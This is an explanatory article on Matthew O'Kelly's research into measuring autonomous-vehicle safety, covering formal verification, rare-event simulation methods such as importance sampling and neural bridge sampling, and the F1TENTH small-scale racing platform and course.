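# Matthew O'Kelly and the safety testing of autonomous vehicles

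## O'Kelly's training and career, and the problem of testing self-driving cars

Matthew O'Kelly is an engineer who works on measuring the safety of autonomous vehicles, cars driven by software. The central software, called a driving policy, turns data from the car's cameras and laser scanners into steering, throttle and braking. With colleagues at Stanford and MIT, O'Kelly developed ways to estimate in simulation how often such a car would crash. He also led F1TENTH, a project that builds and races autonomous cars at one-tenth scale, and co-founded the testing company Trustworthy AI, which the self-driving company Waymo later bought.

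Serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, so a self-driving car can go a long way without one and still be less safe than a human driver. In a 2016 study that O'Kelly's papers cite, Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating safety on the road would take hundreds of millions of miles, or hundreds of billions under some assumptions. Few developers could drive that far, and those that tried would expose the public to an unproven car. That leaves mathematical proof and simulation. O'Kelly started with proof and moved to simulation for reasons that shaped most of his later work.

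### Training and career

O'Kelly earned a B.S. and an M.S. in mechanical engineering at Ohio State University, then went to the University of Pennsylvania for a doctorate in electrical and systems engineering under Rahul Mangharam, who works on safety-critical software for medical devices and vehicles. He held a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation there. The University of Pennsylvania's *ESE Thesis Defense* (2021) notice lists four stays elsewhere: with Shinpei Kato at Nagoya University in 2015, in Russ Tedrake's Robot Locomotion Group at MIT in 2017, with John Duchi at Stanford in 2018, and as an intern in the autonomous vehicles group at Intel Labs the same year. Kato, Tedrake and Duchi became his co-authors.

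O'Kelly defended his thesis, *Accelerated Risk Assessment And Domain Adaptation For Autonomous Vehicles* (O'Kelly, 2021), on 2 April 2021, with Tedrake on the committee. In it, he asks how engineers can measure the risk that a self-driving car poses when a good car fails too rarely for its failures to be easily observed. He also asks how they can adapt a car's existing software to new conditions without endless trial and error. For example, a highway autopilot designed for a sedan may have to work on a semi-truck. Most of the components carry over, but their settings do not, and a small change in one module can cause unsafe behaviour elsewhere in the system. O'Kelly proposes using automated search to tune the modules together, and he tests this on the small race cars because racing penalises both reckless and timid driving.

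O'Kelly co-founded Trustworthy AI while he was still a doctoral student. Mangharam's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) records the company's sale to Waymo and lists O'Kelly as a senior scientist there in October 2023. Papers from 2025 still give Waymo as his affiliation, and Waymo's research site lists him as a co-author of Schumann, Engström and colleagues' *active inference based modeling of human driver collision avoidance behavior*.

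### What a proof of safety involves

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system can never break a stated rule. Chip designers have long used it, and Mangharam's group wanted something similar for machines that move and machines that treat patients. One of O'Kelly's first papers, listed on the University of Pennsylvania's *O'Kelly, Matthew* page, was a 2015 collaboration with Sanjian Chen and three others. They modelled how blood glucose is controlled in diabetic patients during heart surgery, and began checking the model with dReach, a verification program that O'Kelly soon applied to driving.

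A self-driving car typically plans in layers. A behavioural planner decides what to do next, such as changing lane or stopping at a junction. A motion planner then computes a smooth path, and a tracking controller steers the car along it. Earlier verification work tended to treat the layers separately and to divide the car's possible positions and speeds into cells. Coarse cells rule out paths the real car could take, while fine ones make the problem too large to solve. Engineers also had to put a wide buffer around every obstacle, which made many good plans count as unsafe. *APEX* (O'Kelly, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool that checks the behavioural planner and the motion planner together. An engineer can use it to trace a decision to change lane through to where the car ends up, including in sharp evasive manoeuvres.

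O'Kelly works through a lane change of this kind in his thesis. The test car approaches a slower car and pulls out to pass it. The slower car may travel at any speed from a standstill to 11.1 metres per second, and the test car knows its own position, heading and speed only to within stated margins. dReach checks every combination of these values at once. The first run took 31 seconds and found a counterexample in which the car ahead stops and the test car, having misjudged its own starting state badly enough, clips the other car's rear left bumper. O'Kelly and his colleagues then made the test car pull out earlier and narrowed the margin of error on its position and speed. The second run took just over six minutes and found the lane change safe.

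That verdict covers every starting state within the margins, which no number of test drives could do. It depends on better position and speed estimates, which the researchers assumed but did not produce. The car is provably safe partly because it is more cautious, changing lanes sooner than it otherwise would.

### The 2017 toolchain

The next step was to make such checks routine. O'Kelly, Abbas and Mangharam (2017), in *Computer-Aided Design for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, presented a toolchain called AVCAD, with a formal language for describing driving scenarios. Each description has five parts:

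- the agents, meaning the car under test, the other vehicles and the road;
- the traffic laws;
- the goal that the car must reach within a time limit;
- the set of possible starting states;
- the conditions that end the scenario.

The laws are written as formulas in Metric Temporal Logic, a notation for rules about time. A speed limit, for example, becomes a statement that the speed stays below 50 throughout the scenario.

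AVCAD passes the description to two programs, dReach and S-TaLiRo. dReach attempts a proof. S-TaLiRo does falsification, which means it searches for any case in which the system fails, regardless of how likely that case is. It gives each simulated drive a robustness score, which is positive if the drive obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it. The size of the score measures how far the drive could have been disturbed without changing that result. S-TaLiRo uses low scores to guide the search towards failures. If a failure exists, the probability of finding it approaches one as the search continues, but a search that has found no failure so far does not prove that none exists.

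The toolchain came with five of the 36 scenarios on a federal list. The 36 together account for over 95% of accidents in the United States, but the paper does not give the share for the five. O'Kelly and colleagues work through three of the five in detail. In the highway on-ramp scenario, S-TaLiRo needed 8 seconds to show that a standard cruise controller, designed for straight roads, kept switching between two modes and could not hold its path. dReach, the other program, took more than five hours to show the same thing. The search results also suggested that the design was sound on longer ramps, and dReach proved this in about three minutes. A regulator could use such a result because it specifies the conditions under which the controller is safe.

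On a curved highway, S-TaLiRo found a bend where badly chosen controller settings made the test car run into the vehicle in front. After the researchers changed the settings, 10,000 further runs produced no failures, and the car always kept at least 5.5 metres from the others. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the car is safe or provide an estimate of how often it would fail in traffic.

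The third scenario, a right turn from a stop sign onto a main road, caused the most trouble. In the first crash S-TaLiRo found, the other vehicle accelerated into the back of the test car. The researchers judged this unreasonable and added an exit condition that ends the scenario before such a collision. S-TaLiRo then found a real fault in the test car, which failed to yield to an accelerating car. After the researchers corrected it, dReach certified the turn in 42 seconds, and in about nine minutes with more uncertainty added. It is unclear what range of starting positions the second proof covers. The 2017 paper lets the other car start between 9 and 11 metres along the road and the thesis between 8 and 60, but both give identical run times.

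### Where proofs stop

Some of the limits are computational. dReach has to explore every possible sequence of modes, such as waiting, turning and following a lane, and the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the number of modes. Versions of the stop-sign turn with more vehicles or wider starting ranges all timed out. O'Kelly mentions one run that went on for more than a month without progress.

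Other difficulties come from the model. dReach works on a hybrid automaton, a mathematical object that combines equations of motion with switches between modes, and nobody writes driving software in that form. The motion planner in AVCAD solves an optimisation problem that a hybrid automaton cannot express, so the researchers solved it in advance for many sample destinations, fitted a small neural network to the answers, and applied the proof to that network. Perception is even harder to model, because a verifier would need a formal account of how a street scene becomes a camera image and how a large neural network interprets it. O'Kelly's models reduce all of this to a margin of error on position and speed, so a proof about them may be of little use for judging a car whose cameras miss a pedestrian.

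Falsification needs no such translation, because it only requires running the system and observing what happens. This makes it suitable for black-box testing, in which engineers test a whole system through its inputs and outputs without looking inside. The rest of the thesis keeps this as a requirement. Testing every case is impractical, though. O'Kelly's lane-change example has two cars with seven state variables each. Trying ten values per variable would require 10^14 simulations, which would take about 30 million years at ten seconds each.

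### From proof to probability

Faster computers would ease some of these problems. They would not resolve the first objection that O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) raise in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, which is that nobody can satisfactorily define a correct driving policy.

Because any car can be hit by another, a verifier will find a crash if the model of traffic includes a driver going the wrong way down the road. The engineer could have predicted this result and learns nothing about the car from it. To get a useful answer, someone has to exclude the crashes that are not the car's fault, which requires rules for assigning blame. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that such rules run into logical inconsistency, multiply with every new combination of circumstances, and ultimately depend on subjective judgement. Their example is a car that runs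 a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind it. Whether that was correct depends on whom the car endangered and whether the rules explicitly forbid it.

The stop-sign turn is an example of the difficulty in O'Kelly's own work. In 2017 he and his co-authors excluded the rear-end crash because, they wrote, liability in such accidents "always falls on the trailing vehicle's operator". In the same passage of his thesis, O'Kelly changed "always" to "usually but not always".

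One reply is to write better rules, such as responsibility-sensitive safety, a formal scheme that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. O'Kelly's counterexample is a robotaxi that is guaranteed never to cause an accident for which it is legally liable, but that another driver hits from behind every morning at the same four-way stop. No skilled human driver has a record like that, and no passenger would put up with it. The car meets its specification, but the way it drives is still dangerous. Even a complete set of blame rules would leave out how often crashes happen, which is what passengers care about.

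In their 2018 paper, O'Kelly and his co-authors ask how probable a failure is in ordinary traffic, whereas verification and falsification are used to determine whether one exists at all. Their model can therefore still include the wrong-way driver, weighted by how likely he is to appear.

One drawback of replacing proof with probability is that a proof covers every case in its model, however rare, so it still holds if traffic habits change, while a probability may not. The 2018 paper says that its estimate is meaningful only if the model of ordinary traffic is accurate, and that building that model is a hard statistical task in itself. It describes verification as complementary to its own method. This seems right, since the argument from blame counts against proving a whole car safe on open roads, not against proofs about its parts. Someone still has to decide what counts as dangerous and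 how much danger is acceptable, but a regulator can state these decisions as numbers and argue about them in public.

### The target, and why counting failures is slow

The new question needs three ingredients. The base distribution, P0, is a probability model of ordinary traffic. A draw from it, X, fixes everything about one simulated situation apart from the car under test: the weather, say, where the other vehicles start and how their drivers behave. The safety measure, f, gives the resulting drive a score, which is low when the drive was dangerous. In the 2018 paper this is the smallest time-to-collision during the drive, where time-to-collision means the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of two seconds. The threshold, γ, is the score at or below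 which a drive counts as a dangerous event. The quantity to estimate is then

p = P0(f(X) ≤ γ),

the probability that a drive in ordinary traffic turns out dangerous. Nothing in the definition refers to blame or to the inner workings of the driving policy, so it applies equally to a car that runs on neural networks.

The obvious way to estimate p is naive Monte Carlo: draw N situations from P0, simulate each one, and divide the number of dangerous drives by N. The method is unbiased and easy to spread across many computers. The number of runs does not depend on how many variables describe the scene, which is a great improvement on the 30-million-year grid. Its weakness lies in the size of the error relative to p, which is typically about

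√((1 − p) / (N p)).

When p is small, 1 − p is close to one, so setting the expression equal to a target relative error ε and solving for N gives roughly 1/(p ε²) runs.

If one drive in 100,000 is dangerous (p = 0.00001) and an error of about 10% is acceptable (ε = 0.1), the formula gives 100,000 × 100, or ten million simulations. About a hundred of those runs will be dangerous, and the engineer estimates p from that count, which typically varies by about ten either way, or 10%. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

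Ten million runs of ten seconds each add up to more than three years of simulated driving for a single version of the software. If the engineers then make the car ten times safer, measuring its risk to the same relative accuracy takes more than thirty years of simulated driving.

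## Estimating crash probability in simulation with Stanford and MIT

Naive Monte Carlo is slow because nearly all of its runs are uneventful. In their 2018 paper, O'Kelly and colleagues aimed to simulate dangerous situations more often, then correct for the oversampling so that the estimated crash probability still described ordinary traffic. O'Kelly shared first authorship with Aman Sinha and Hongseok Namkoong of Stanford. John Duchi and Russ Tedrake were the senior authors.

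### A model of ordinary traffic

To build the base distribution P0, the researchers learned the behaviour of the other drivers from NGSim, a public set of traffic recordings by the US Department of Transportation. The recordings include traffic on a stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California.

The simplest way to copy a driver is to train a neural network to predict what the driver did in each recorded situation. Such a network does badly once it drifts into a situation missing from the recordings. The researchers therefore used generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains two networks against each other. The generator controls a simulated car, and the discriminator classifies each action as the generator's or a real person's. The generator receives a reward whenever the discriminator classifies its action as human. Because it trains in simulation, the generator also learns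 to cope with positions that no recorded driver was in.

Because one trained network gives only one style of driving, the researchers trained several and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the networks' last layer. Each draw from this distribution gives the surrounding cars a slightly different style.

The test scene has six cars, one of them under test, on about two kilometres of a simulated I-80. P0 also varies each car's starting point within a 40-metre band, its position and heading in the lane, and its speed, from 10 to 20 metres per second. The researchers assumed these ranges and took only the driving style from the recordings. They tested two driving policies. The non-vision policy uses simulated laser scans, while the vision policy uses game-engine images to steer and laser scans to control the throttle.

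The simulator measures time to collision from the centre of the test car to the edge of the other vehicle, and a run ends when the two bodies touch, so even a crash has a score above zero. Sideswipes score lowest because a car's sides are closer to its centre than its bumpers are. The paper's supplementary videos include a crash and a near miss that both score 0.23 seconds, and another crash that scores 0.56. The probability p that the researchers estimate is therefore related to the probability of a crash but not equal to it.

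### Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

Importance sampling means drawing dangerous situations more often than they occur and then reweighting the results. If the sampler produces a certain kind of cut-in 20 times as often as ordinary traffic does, each such run counts as one twentieth of a run. Write p0 for the probability density of a situation under P0 and pθ for its density under the new sampling distribution. The estimate from N runs is

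p̂ = (1/N) Σ [p0(Xi) / pθ(Xi)] · 1{f(Xi) ≤ γ},

where the last factor is 1 if the run was dangerous and 0 otherwise.

An ideal sampler would draw only dangerous situations, in proportion to their probability under P0. Every run would then have a weight of exactly p, and a single run would give the right answer. Nobody can build this sampler without already knowing p, but it serves as a target. The cross-entropy method approaches it in rounds. For the non-vision policy, the researchers used these settings:

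1. Draw 5,000 situations from the current sampling distribution and simulate them.
2. Keep the most dangerous 1%.
3. Shift the sampling distribution towards those runs, weighting each by p0/pθ so that plausible dangers count for more than freakish ones.
4. Repeat for 100 rounds, then use the distribution from the round whose most dangerous 1% had the lowest cut-off score.

The weight p0/pθ is the product of one factor for each of a situation's roughly 500 variables, so it can easily become very large or close to zero. The researchers tightly limited the search for this reason, and also to keep the simulated drivers recognisably human. For example, the average of each network weight could move by no more than 0.01. Within these limits, the search shifted towards situations where the test car was boxed in and the cars behind it were 20% faster.

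### What the 2018 results show

This table gives the estimates for the non-vision policy, in dangerous drives per million, with standard errors.

| Threshold γ (seconds) | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Naive, 100,000 runs | Naive, 1.3 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 | 12.4 ± 3.1 |
| 0.15 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 | 80.6 ± 7.9 |
| 0.19 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,330 ± 32 |
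| 0.20 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,860 ± 38 |

At γ = 0.14, the naive estimate from 100,000 runs is based on only two dangerous drives. The cross-entropy method lowers the standard error from 14.1 to 8.9. Naive sampling would need about two and a half times as many runs to achieve the same reduction. At γ = 0.20, where dangerous drives are over a hundred times more common, the cross-entropy estimate is no longer more precise.

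The speed-up of 2 to 20 times given in the paper's abstract refers to how many more dangerous runs the method produces. It produces 3 to 10 times as many for the non-vision policy and up to 18 times as many for the vision policy. The additional dangerous runs do not reduce the error in proportion, because their weights vary.

The comparison also leaves out the search, which took 500,000 simulations (100 rounds of 5,000) on top of the 100,000 in the table. If the researchers had used all 600,000 for naive Monte Carlo, the standard error at γ = 0.14 would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. For this policy, the method used more simulations than it saved, although the researchers were also using the search runs to tune its settings.

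The evidence for the method is stronger with the vision policy. Its simulations ran about 15 times slower, so the researchers cut the search to 20 rounds of 1,000 runs and used 50,000 runs for the estimate. The results table is captioned "non-vision", but the researchers attribute it to the vision policy in the text, so the caption appears to be a slip. At γ = 0.22, the cross-entropy estimate was 59 ± 18 per million, against 113 ± 46 for naive Monte Carlo. If the true value is near 59, then 70,000 naive runs would have had a standard error of about 29, so the cross-entropy method was more precise here even when the search runs are counted.

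All four cross-entropy estimates for the vision policy are lower than the naive ones, which is more worrying. At γ = 0.24, the cross-entropy estimate is 190 ± 31 and the naive estimate is 432 ± 90, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. The gap at γ = 0.19 in the table above is about as large. This may be due to chance, since results at neighbouring thresholds share the same runs, and the researchers did not do a larger naive run of the vision policy to settle the question. But importance sampling is prone to this kind of error. If the sampler rarely visits one dangerous region, the runs that would have carried large weights are missing, and both the estimate and its standard error are misleadingly small. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, warn that such underestimates of a failure rate are extremely hard to detect. Their own sampler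 needed only 2.4 times fewer runs than naive Monte Carlo in a cut-in scenario with a crash probability of about 20 per million.

### Neural bridge sampling

In the 2018 paper, O'Kelly and his co-authors left methods that cope better with many variables to future work. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues presented one such method in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020). It builds on multilevel splitting, which expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose one drive in ten has a time-to-collision below four seconds, one in ten of those falls below two seconds, and so on through five levels. The probability of a drive passing all five is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000, but each step involves only a one-in-ten event. At each level the program discards the safer runs, copies the rest, and varies the copies at random while keeping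 them below that level.

Each level is a hard barrier. A run just above it and a run far above it are both simply out, so the barrier gives no hint about which way to move. Sinha and colleagues replaced it with a smooth penalty. Their k-th distribution has the density, up to a constant,

ρk(x) = p0(x) · exp(−βk · max(f(x) − γ, 0)).

When β = 0, the distribution is that of ordinary traffic. As β grows, situations become less probable the further they are from danger, until only dangerous ones remain. The penalty is smooth almost everywhere, so its gradient (the direction in which it changes fastest) can steer the search. The program moves each sample like a ball rolling over a landscape, drawn towards both dangerous situations and those common in P0. This motion preserves volume, so the probabilities don't need to be corrected for crowding. Pushing samples straight downhill towards danger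 would crowd them together and distort the probabilities, and correcting for that would require second derivatives, which take a great deal of computation.

Next comes the probability itself. Let Zk be the total mass under ρk. Then p is the product of the ratios Zk/Zk−1, multiplied by the fraction of the final samples that are dangerous. The method estimates each ratio with samples from both neighbours:

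Zk/Zk−1 = (average of √(ρk/ρk−1) over samples from k−1) ÷ (average of √(ρk−1/ρk) over samples from k).

The square roots come from a "bridge" distribution halfway between the two. This works well only where neighbouring distributions overlap. Adding more steps would increase the overlap but require more simulations, so the researchers instead transform the space with a normalizing flow, a neural network whose mapping can be reversed. The flow reshapes each set of samples into something close to a standard bell curve. This brings the two distributions closer together without changing the ratio, and training the flow takes no extra simulations.

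Sinha and colleagues proved that the computation needed to estimate p, the probability of a dangerous drive, to a given relative accuracy grows with the square of the logarithm of p, provided that there are many samples, they mix well and neighbouring distributions overlap enough. If a car became ten times safer, going from one dangerous drive in 100,000 to one in a million, estimating p would then take 44% more computation, rather than ten times as much.

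Sinha and colleagues tested the method on several simulated tasks and gave every method the same number of simulations, including those spent on searching. One task, which bears directly on O'Kelly's earlier work, used a controller that drives an underpowered car up a hill. Other researchers had formally verified the controller for any start within a certain range at zero speed. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the controller failed about 16 times per million, though the proof still held because it did not cover those conditions.

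The most telling test compared two agents in a car-racing game. AttentionAgentRacer scored 903 points on average and WorldModelRacer 899, but AttentionAgentRacer scored 150 or fewer in about 25 races per million, compared with about 9.5 per million for WorldModelRacer. An engineer who looked only at the averages would have had no reason to prefer WorldModelRacer, the safer agent. The relative mean-square errors over ten trials are given below, where a value of 1 means that the estimate is typically off by as much as the probability itself.

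| Method | AttentionAgentRacer | WorldModelRacer |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Multilevel splitting | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Bridge sampling without warping | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Neural bridge sampling | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Most of the gain comes from the warping, but the best method is still typically off by 48% for one agent and 35% for the other. The table also shows only the scatter between trials, not bias. Each reference value came from two million naive runs, which at these rates means about 50 failures for one agent and 19 for the other, too few to reveal a modest bias. The game also provides no gradients, because it renders images as it runs, so the researchers had to approximate them with a second statistical model. Testing a self-driving car that steers by camera would pose the same problem.

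### When the traffic model is wrong

All of these error figures assume that P0 is accurate. If half of a car's dangerous drives involve tailgating, and real drivers tailgate twice as often as the simulated ones, the true risk is about one and a half times the estimate. Running more simulations would not reveal this error.

The I-80 recordings are a weak basis for modelling dangerous driving. According to *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008), they cover 5,648 vehicles over about 500 metres of road during three 15-minute periods in April 2005. That is roughly 1,750 miles of driving. Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles, so one crash would be expected in about 190 times as much driving. The raw data also contain collisions that never happened and physically impossible accelerations, according to *The highD Dataset*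 (2018). The simulated drivers' behaviour in the last second before an impact is therefore largely extrapolated.

O'Kelly and his co-authors anticipated the objection in 2018, replying that even with an inaccurate P0 the search still efficiently finds dangerous situations, including some that a verifier would miss because its blame rules exclude them. This is a fair defence of the search, since an engineer can fix a fault without knowing exactly how common it is. But the probability estimate, which was the reason for preferring this approach to falsification, still depends on an accurate P0, as does the ranking of failures by likelihood. The 2020 paper assumes that P0 is known and acknowledges that a gap between P0 and reality could lead to overconfidence in a system. It suggests pairing the method with software that detects unfamiliar road conditions, or computing the worst case over a range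 of traffic models.

### Rare-event testing in 2026

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan make the most direct attempt to repair P0 in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They add human error to a traffic model they learned from ordinary driving. At each moment, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjust how often each kind of error occurs until the mix of crashes resembles the mix in official records. They also keep the importance weights manageable by altering only the vehicle that poses the greatest danger at a given moment and leaving the rest to drive normally.

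Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, that human drivers in this simulation crash 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had tuned the model to crash statistics, but the 2018 work had no such check. Liu, Wang and colleagues then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate. A system that crashes about every 330 miles hardly needs rare-event methods, so the harder test, on a system that rarely crashes, is still to come. The researchers also gave the software the true positions of other vehicles, which bypassed its perception, whereas the 2018 simulator had included perception for the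 vision policy.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger driver, a commercial truck planner from Torc Robotics. They added errors to the truck's estimate of a neighbouring vehicle's position. Naive Monte Carlo found no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs each, one search method caused a collision in 95% of 300 runs and another in 3%. The first method's higher rate is not a better result, because its failures all followed a similar pattern and were far less likely to occur than the second's. Warner and colleagues did not measure the real sensor errors and treated their noise model as an upper limit, so their results do not estimate how often the truck would fail on the road.

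People in industry share this worry about realism. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), five practitioners at Volvo Cars rated 12 open questions about testing, and the credibility of simulation scored 4.2 out of 5. Only two questions scored higher, both about systems in which one network handles everything from sensors to steering.

Sampling methods have advanced faster than traffic models. Namkoong, now at Columbia, co-wrote *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), which applies importance sampling to rare outputs of language models. For events rarer than one in ten million in their most verifiable tests, the researchers report an average gain of over 800 times on naive Monte Carlo, even after counting the training of the sampler. The language model under test defines the base distribution exactly, whereas anyone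 testing a car in traffic has to work without an exact base distribution.

### Views on policy

The 2020 paper ends with a broader impact statement, where O'Kelly and his co-authors give their plainest published views on policy. They object to companies releasing "beta" self-driving features, citing Tesla's Autopilot as an example, because this turns public roads into a simulator for training the software. They want industry and policymakers to develop safety standards together while avoiding regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. They point out that aerospace already has such standards.

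They cite an argument by the ethicists Sparrow and Howard that once self-driving cars drive better than people, it will be morally wrong not to deploy them. They offer their method as a way to tell when that has happened.

More broadly, they hope that risk can serve as a common language for engineers, regulators and the public. A probability lets people compare two very different cars, and a layperson can grasp it more easily than a formula in temporal logic. But two companies that use different traffic models could report different risks for the same car, and each would have a reason to choose the model that gave the lower figure. Sinha and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they call on regulators and developers to standardise the conditions in which a system must operate. Whoever sets that standard will largely decide which cars count as safe, so regulatory capture would do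 the most harm there.

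## F1TENTH, a small race car for research and teaching

F1TENTH is an open-source autonomous race car at one-tenth scale, with an accompanying simulator, university course and international race series. O'Kelly led the development of the platform, the course and the competitions, according to his University of Pennsylvania biography. He needed such a car for his thesis work on adapting driving software, because engineers have to drive with adapted software before they know whether it works, and some of those drives end in a crash.

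Racing penalises both recklessness and timidity, so speed alone is not enough to win. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) note in *FormulaZero* that the winner also set the fastest lap in only 33% of Formula One races in 2019.

### Who built it

The project began as a joint effort by Penn, the University of Virginia and the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia in Italy. Its first race took place in Pittsburgh in 2016. *F1/10* (O'Kelly, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) describes the platform under its original name. O'Kelly and Varundev Suresh Babu of Virginia contributed equally to the paper. Their co-authors include Madhur Behl at Virginia, Marko Bertogna and Paolo Burgio in Modena, and Mangharam at Penn. More than 20 institutions were using the car by 2019.

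Suresh Babu and others also designed an early simulator with a realistic model of the car and its sensors. Outside researchers later used the car and this simulator in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). Reachability analysis computes bounds on where a car could be in the next few moments, which applies the idea of a safety proof to a car while it is driving.

### The car, the simulator and the races

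The F1TENTH car is built on a four-wheel-drive radio-controlled car that steers like a full-size car and has a top speed of at least 40 miles per hour. A plate on top holds a laser scanner that measures distances in one horizontal plane, cameras, a motion sensor and an NVIDIA Jetson computer. An open-source motor controller sets the motor's speed and the steering angle, and its readings help the software estimate how far the car has moved. Because its sensors and computer are on board, the car can race in a corridor without external tracking cameras. It costs about $2,400, while some research cars cost over $20,000.

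Crashes are cheap but inconvenient. Replacing one broken plastic part in the steering means taking apart 20 others, so researchers try their software in simulation first. For machine learning, O'Kelly and his co-authors built a simulator that moves its clock forward only when every program has computed its next command. The same inputs therefore always produce the same race, and the simulator runs at about six times real speed.

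To match the simulator to the real car, O'Kelly, Zheng and colleagues (*Tech Report*, 2019) weighed the car at about 3.5 kilograms and balanced it on the edge of a ruler to find its centre of mass. They then swung it from two wires to measure its resistance to turning and dragged it sideways across linoleum to measure its grip.

In the races, every team starts from the same basic car and competes mainly on software. The early events rewarded the fastest lap and the most laps in a fixed time, with one car on the track. Races between cars came later.

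### The course

In *Teaching Autonomous Systems at 1/10th-scale*, Agnihotri, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) describe a course for senior undergraduates and graduate students. Teams of three or four mix programmers with electrical and mechanical engineers, and three races replace exams. In the first race, the car only reacts to its laser scans, following walls and steering for gaps. In the second, it uses a map and follows a planned path. In the third, it has to find a fast line and overtake. Students may use ready-made mapping software only after writing a key part of it themselves, a program that works out how the car has moved by aligning successive laser scans.

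The ethics component takes six hours of class discussion. Students read essays by moral philosophers and technologists and write two responses. They discuss, for example, who is morally responsible for an autonomous system's decisions and whether a designer can program responsibility into it. Students liked this part very much, and several wished other classes had done the same. But most of their essays drifted into generalities, and the teachers planned to cut the readings from six to two at most.

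The first two classes had 16 and 13 students, so the teachers relied on conversations, an anonymous form and course evaluations instead of statistical tests. Of those who responded, 62.5% found the balance of topics adequate, and about a quarter said tuning the car took too much time away from improving their algorithms. Computer science students struggled with some of the mathematics. The teachers introduced a new simulator for the third class, which had 18 students, and teams did over 80% of their development in it.

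This is good evidence that the course is practical and popular, but weaker evidence of what students learned. For example, Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that teams encoded moral constraints in their software, but they describe only readings, discussions and essays.

The course materials are free. The paper's abstract refers to a community of 36 universities. The main text gives a larger count, 36 American and 22 international groups, which includes small companies. By then the organisers had run five races with about ten teams in each.

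### Tuning a car that races alone

TunerCar automatically searches for the settings that give the fastest lap on an empty track. The settings include the racing line, how far ahead the steering program aims, and physical properties such as the car's mass and balance. In the 2019 version, O'Kelly and colleagues simulate 10,000 combinations, keep the fastest 1%, draw the next batch from a distribution fitted to those, and repeat. The cross-entropy method searches for dangerous traffic in much the same way. The 2020 conference version, *TUNERCAR*, reports a 7 to 21% improvement in lap times, and laps more than two seconds faster than expert solutions. Some of the gain may come from the changes to the car itself. The 2019 comparison with past competitors also used mostly simulated laps, while the competitors' times came from real races.

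### FormulaZero: racing an unknown opponent

An opponent makes the problem harder, because teams keep their strategies secret and a car can learn how its rival drives only during the race. Sinha and colleagues split the work into a long preparation in simulation and a fast calculation on the car.

The preparation produces a varied set of fast drivers without using recordings of real drivers. Each simulated driver has a neural network that proposes points to steer toward, and a set of weights for goals such as progress, smoothness and distance from the other car. To score a driver, the program races two copies of it against each other and records the lap time of the one that starts behind.

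The search keeps 160 drivers at each of five "temperatures" and repeatedly makes random changes to their weights. It always accepts a change that lowers the lap time. If a change adds Δ seconds, the search accepts it with probability exp(−βΔ), where β is zero at the hottest level and largest at the coldest. The search therefore explores freely at hot levels and keeps mostly fast drivers at cold ones. Swaps between neighbouring levels let an unusual but fast driver move down to the coldest level. After each round, the program trains the networks to propose the kinds of path their drivers prefer. After 100 iterations, it picks ten drivers from the coldest level as the prototypes, using a sampling method that makes similar drivers unlikely to appear together.

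During a race, the car's software keeps a belief about its opponent, in the form of a weight wᵢ for each prototype. The weights start equal and add up to one. At each step, the software works out how likely each prototype would have been to make the opponent's recent moves, and turns this into a loss Lᵢ, which is low for a good match. It then updates the weights:

wᵢ ← wᵢ exp(−ηLᵢ), rescaled so that the weights again add up to one.

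Here η controls how fast the belief changes. The onboard computer has about a tenth of a second for each plan, too little to check every prototype, so it draws eight at random according to the current weights, with repeats allowed. It then corrects the losses for how likely each prototype was to be drawn. As the belief settles on a few prototypes, the draws repeat more often and the calculation gets faster.

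The last step is to choose a path. The software first discards any path that would lead to a collision. For each remaining path p, it computes a cost cᵢ(p) against each prototype, then asks how high the average cost could be if the belief were somewhat wrong:

robust cost of p = max over q of Σ qᵢcᵢ(p), subject to Σ (qᵢ − wᵢ)²/wᵢ ≤ ρ.

The robustness level ρ limits how far the alternative belief q may differ from w. The car takes the path with the lowest robust cost.

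Suppose there are two prototypes, one that leaves room to pass and one that blocks. Trying to pass carries a penalty of 0 against the first and 10 against the second, and waiting carries a penalty of 3 against either. If the belief is 80% to 20%, passing has an expected penalty of 2, so a car that acts on this belief will pass. With ρ = 0.25, the worst permitted belief puts 40% on the blocker, which raises the expected penalty of passing to 4, so the car waits. The planner becomes less cautious as it gathers evidence, even though ρ stays the same. Once the belief reaches 95% to 5%, the worst permitted belief puts about 16% on the blocker, the expected penalty of passing is 1.6, and the car passes.

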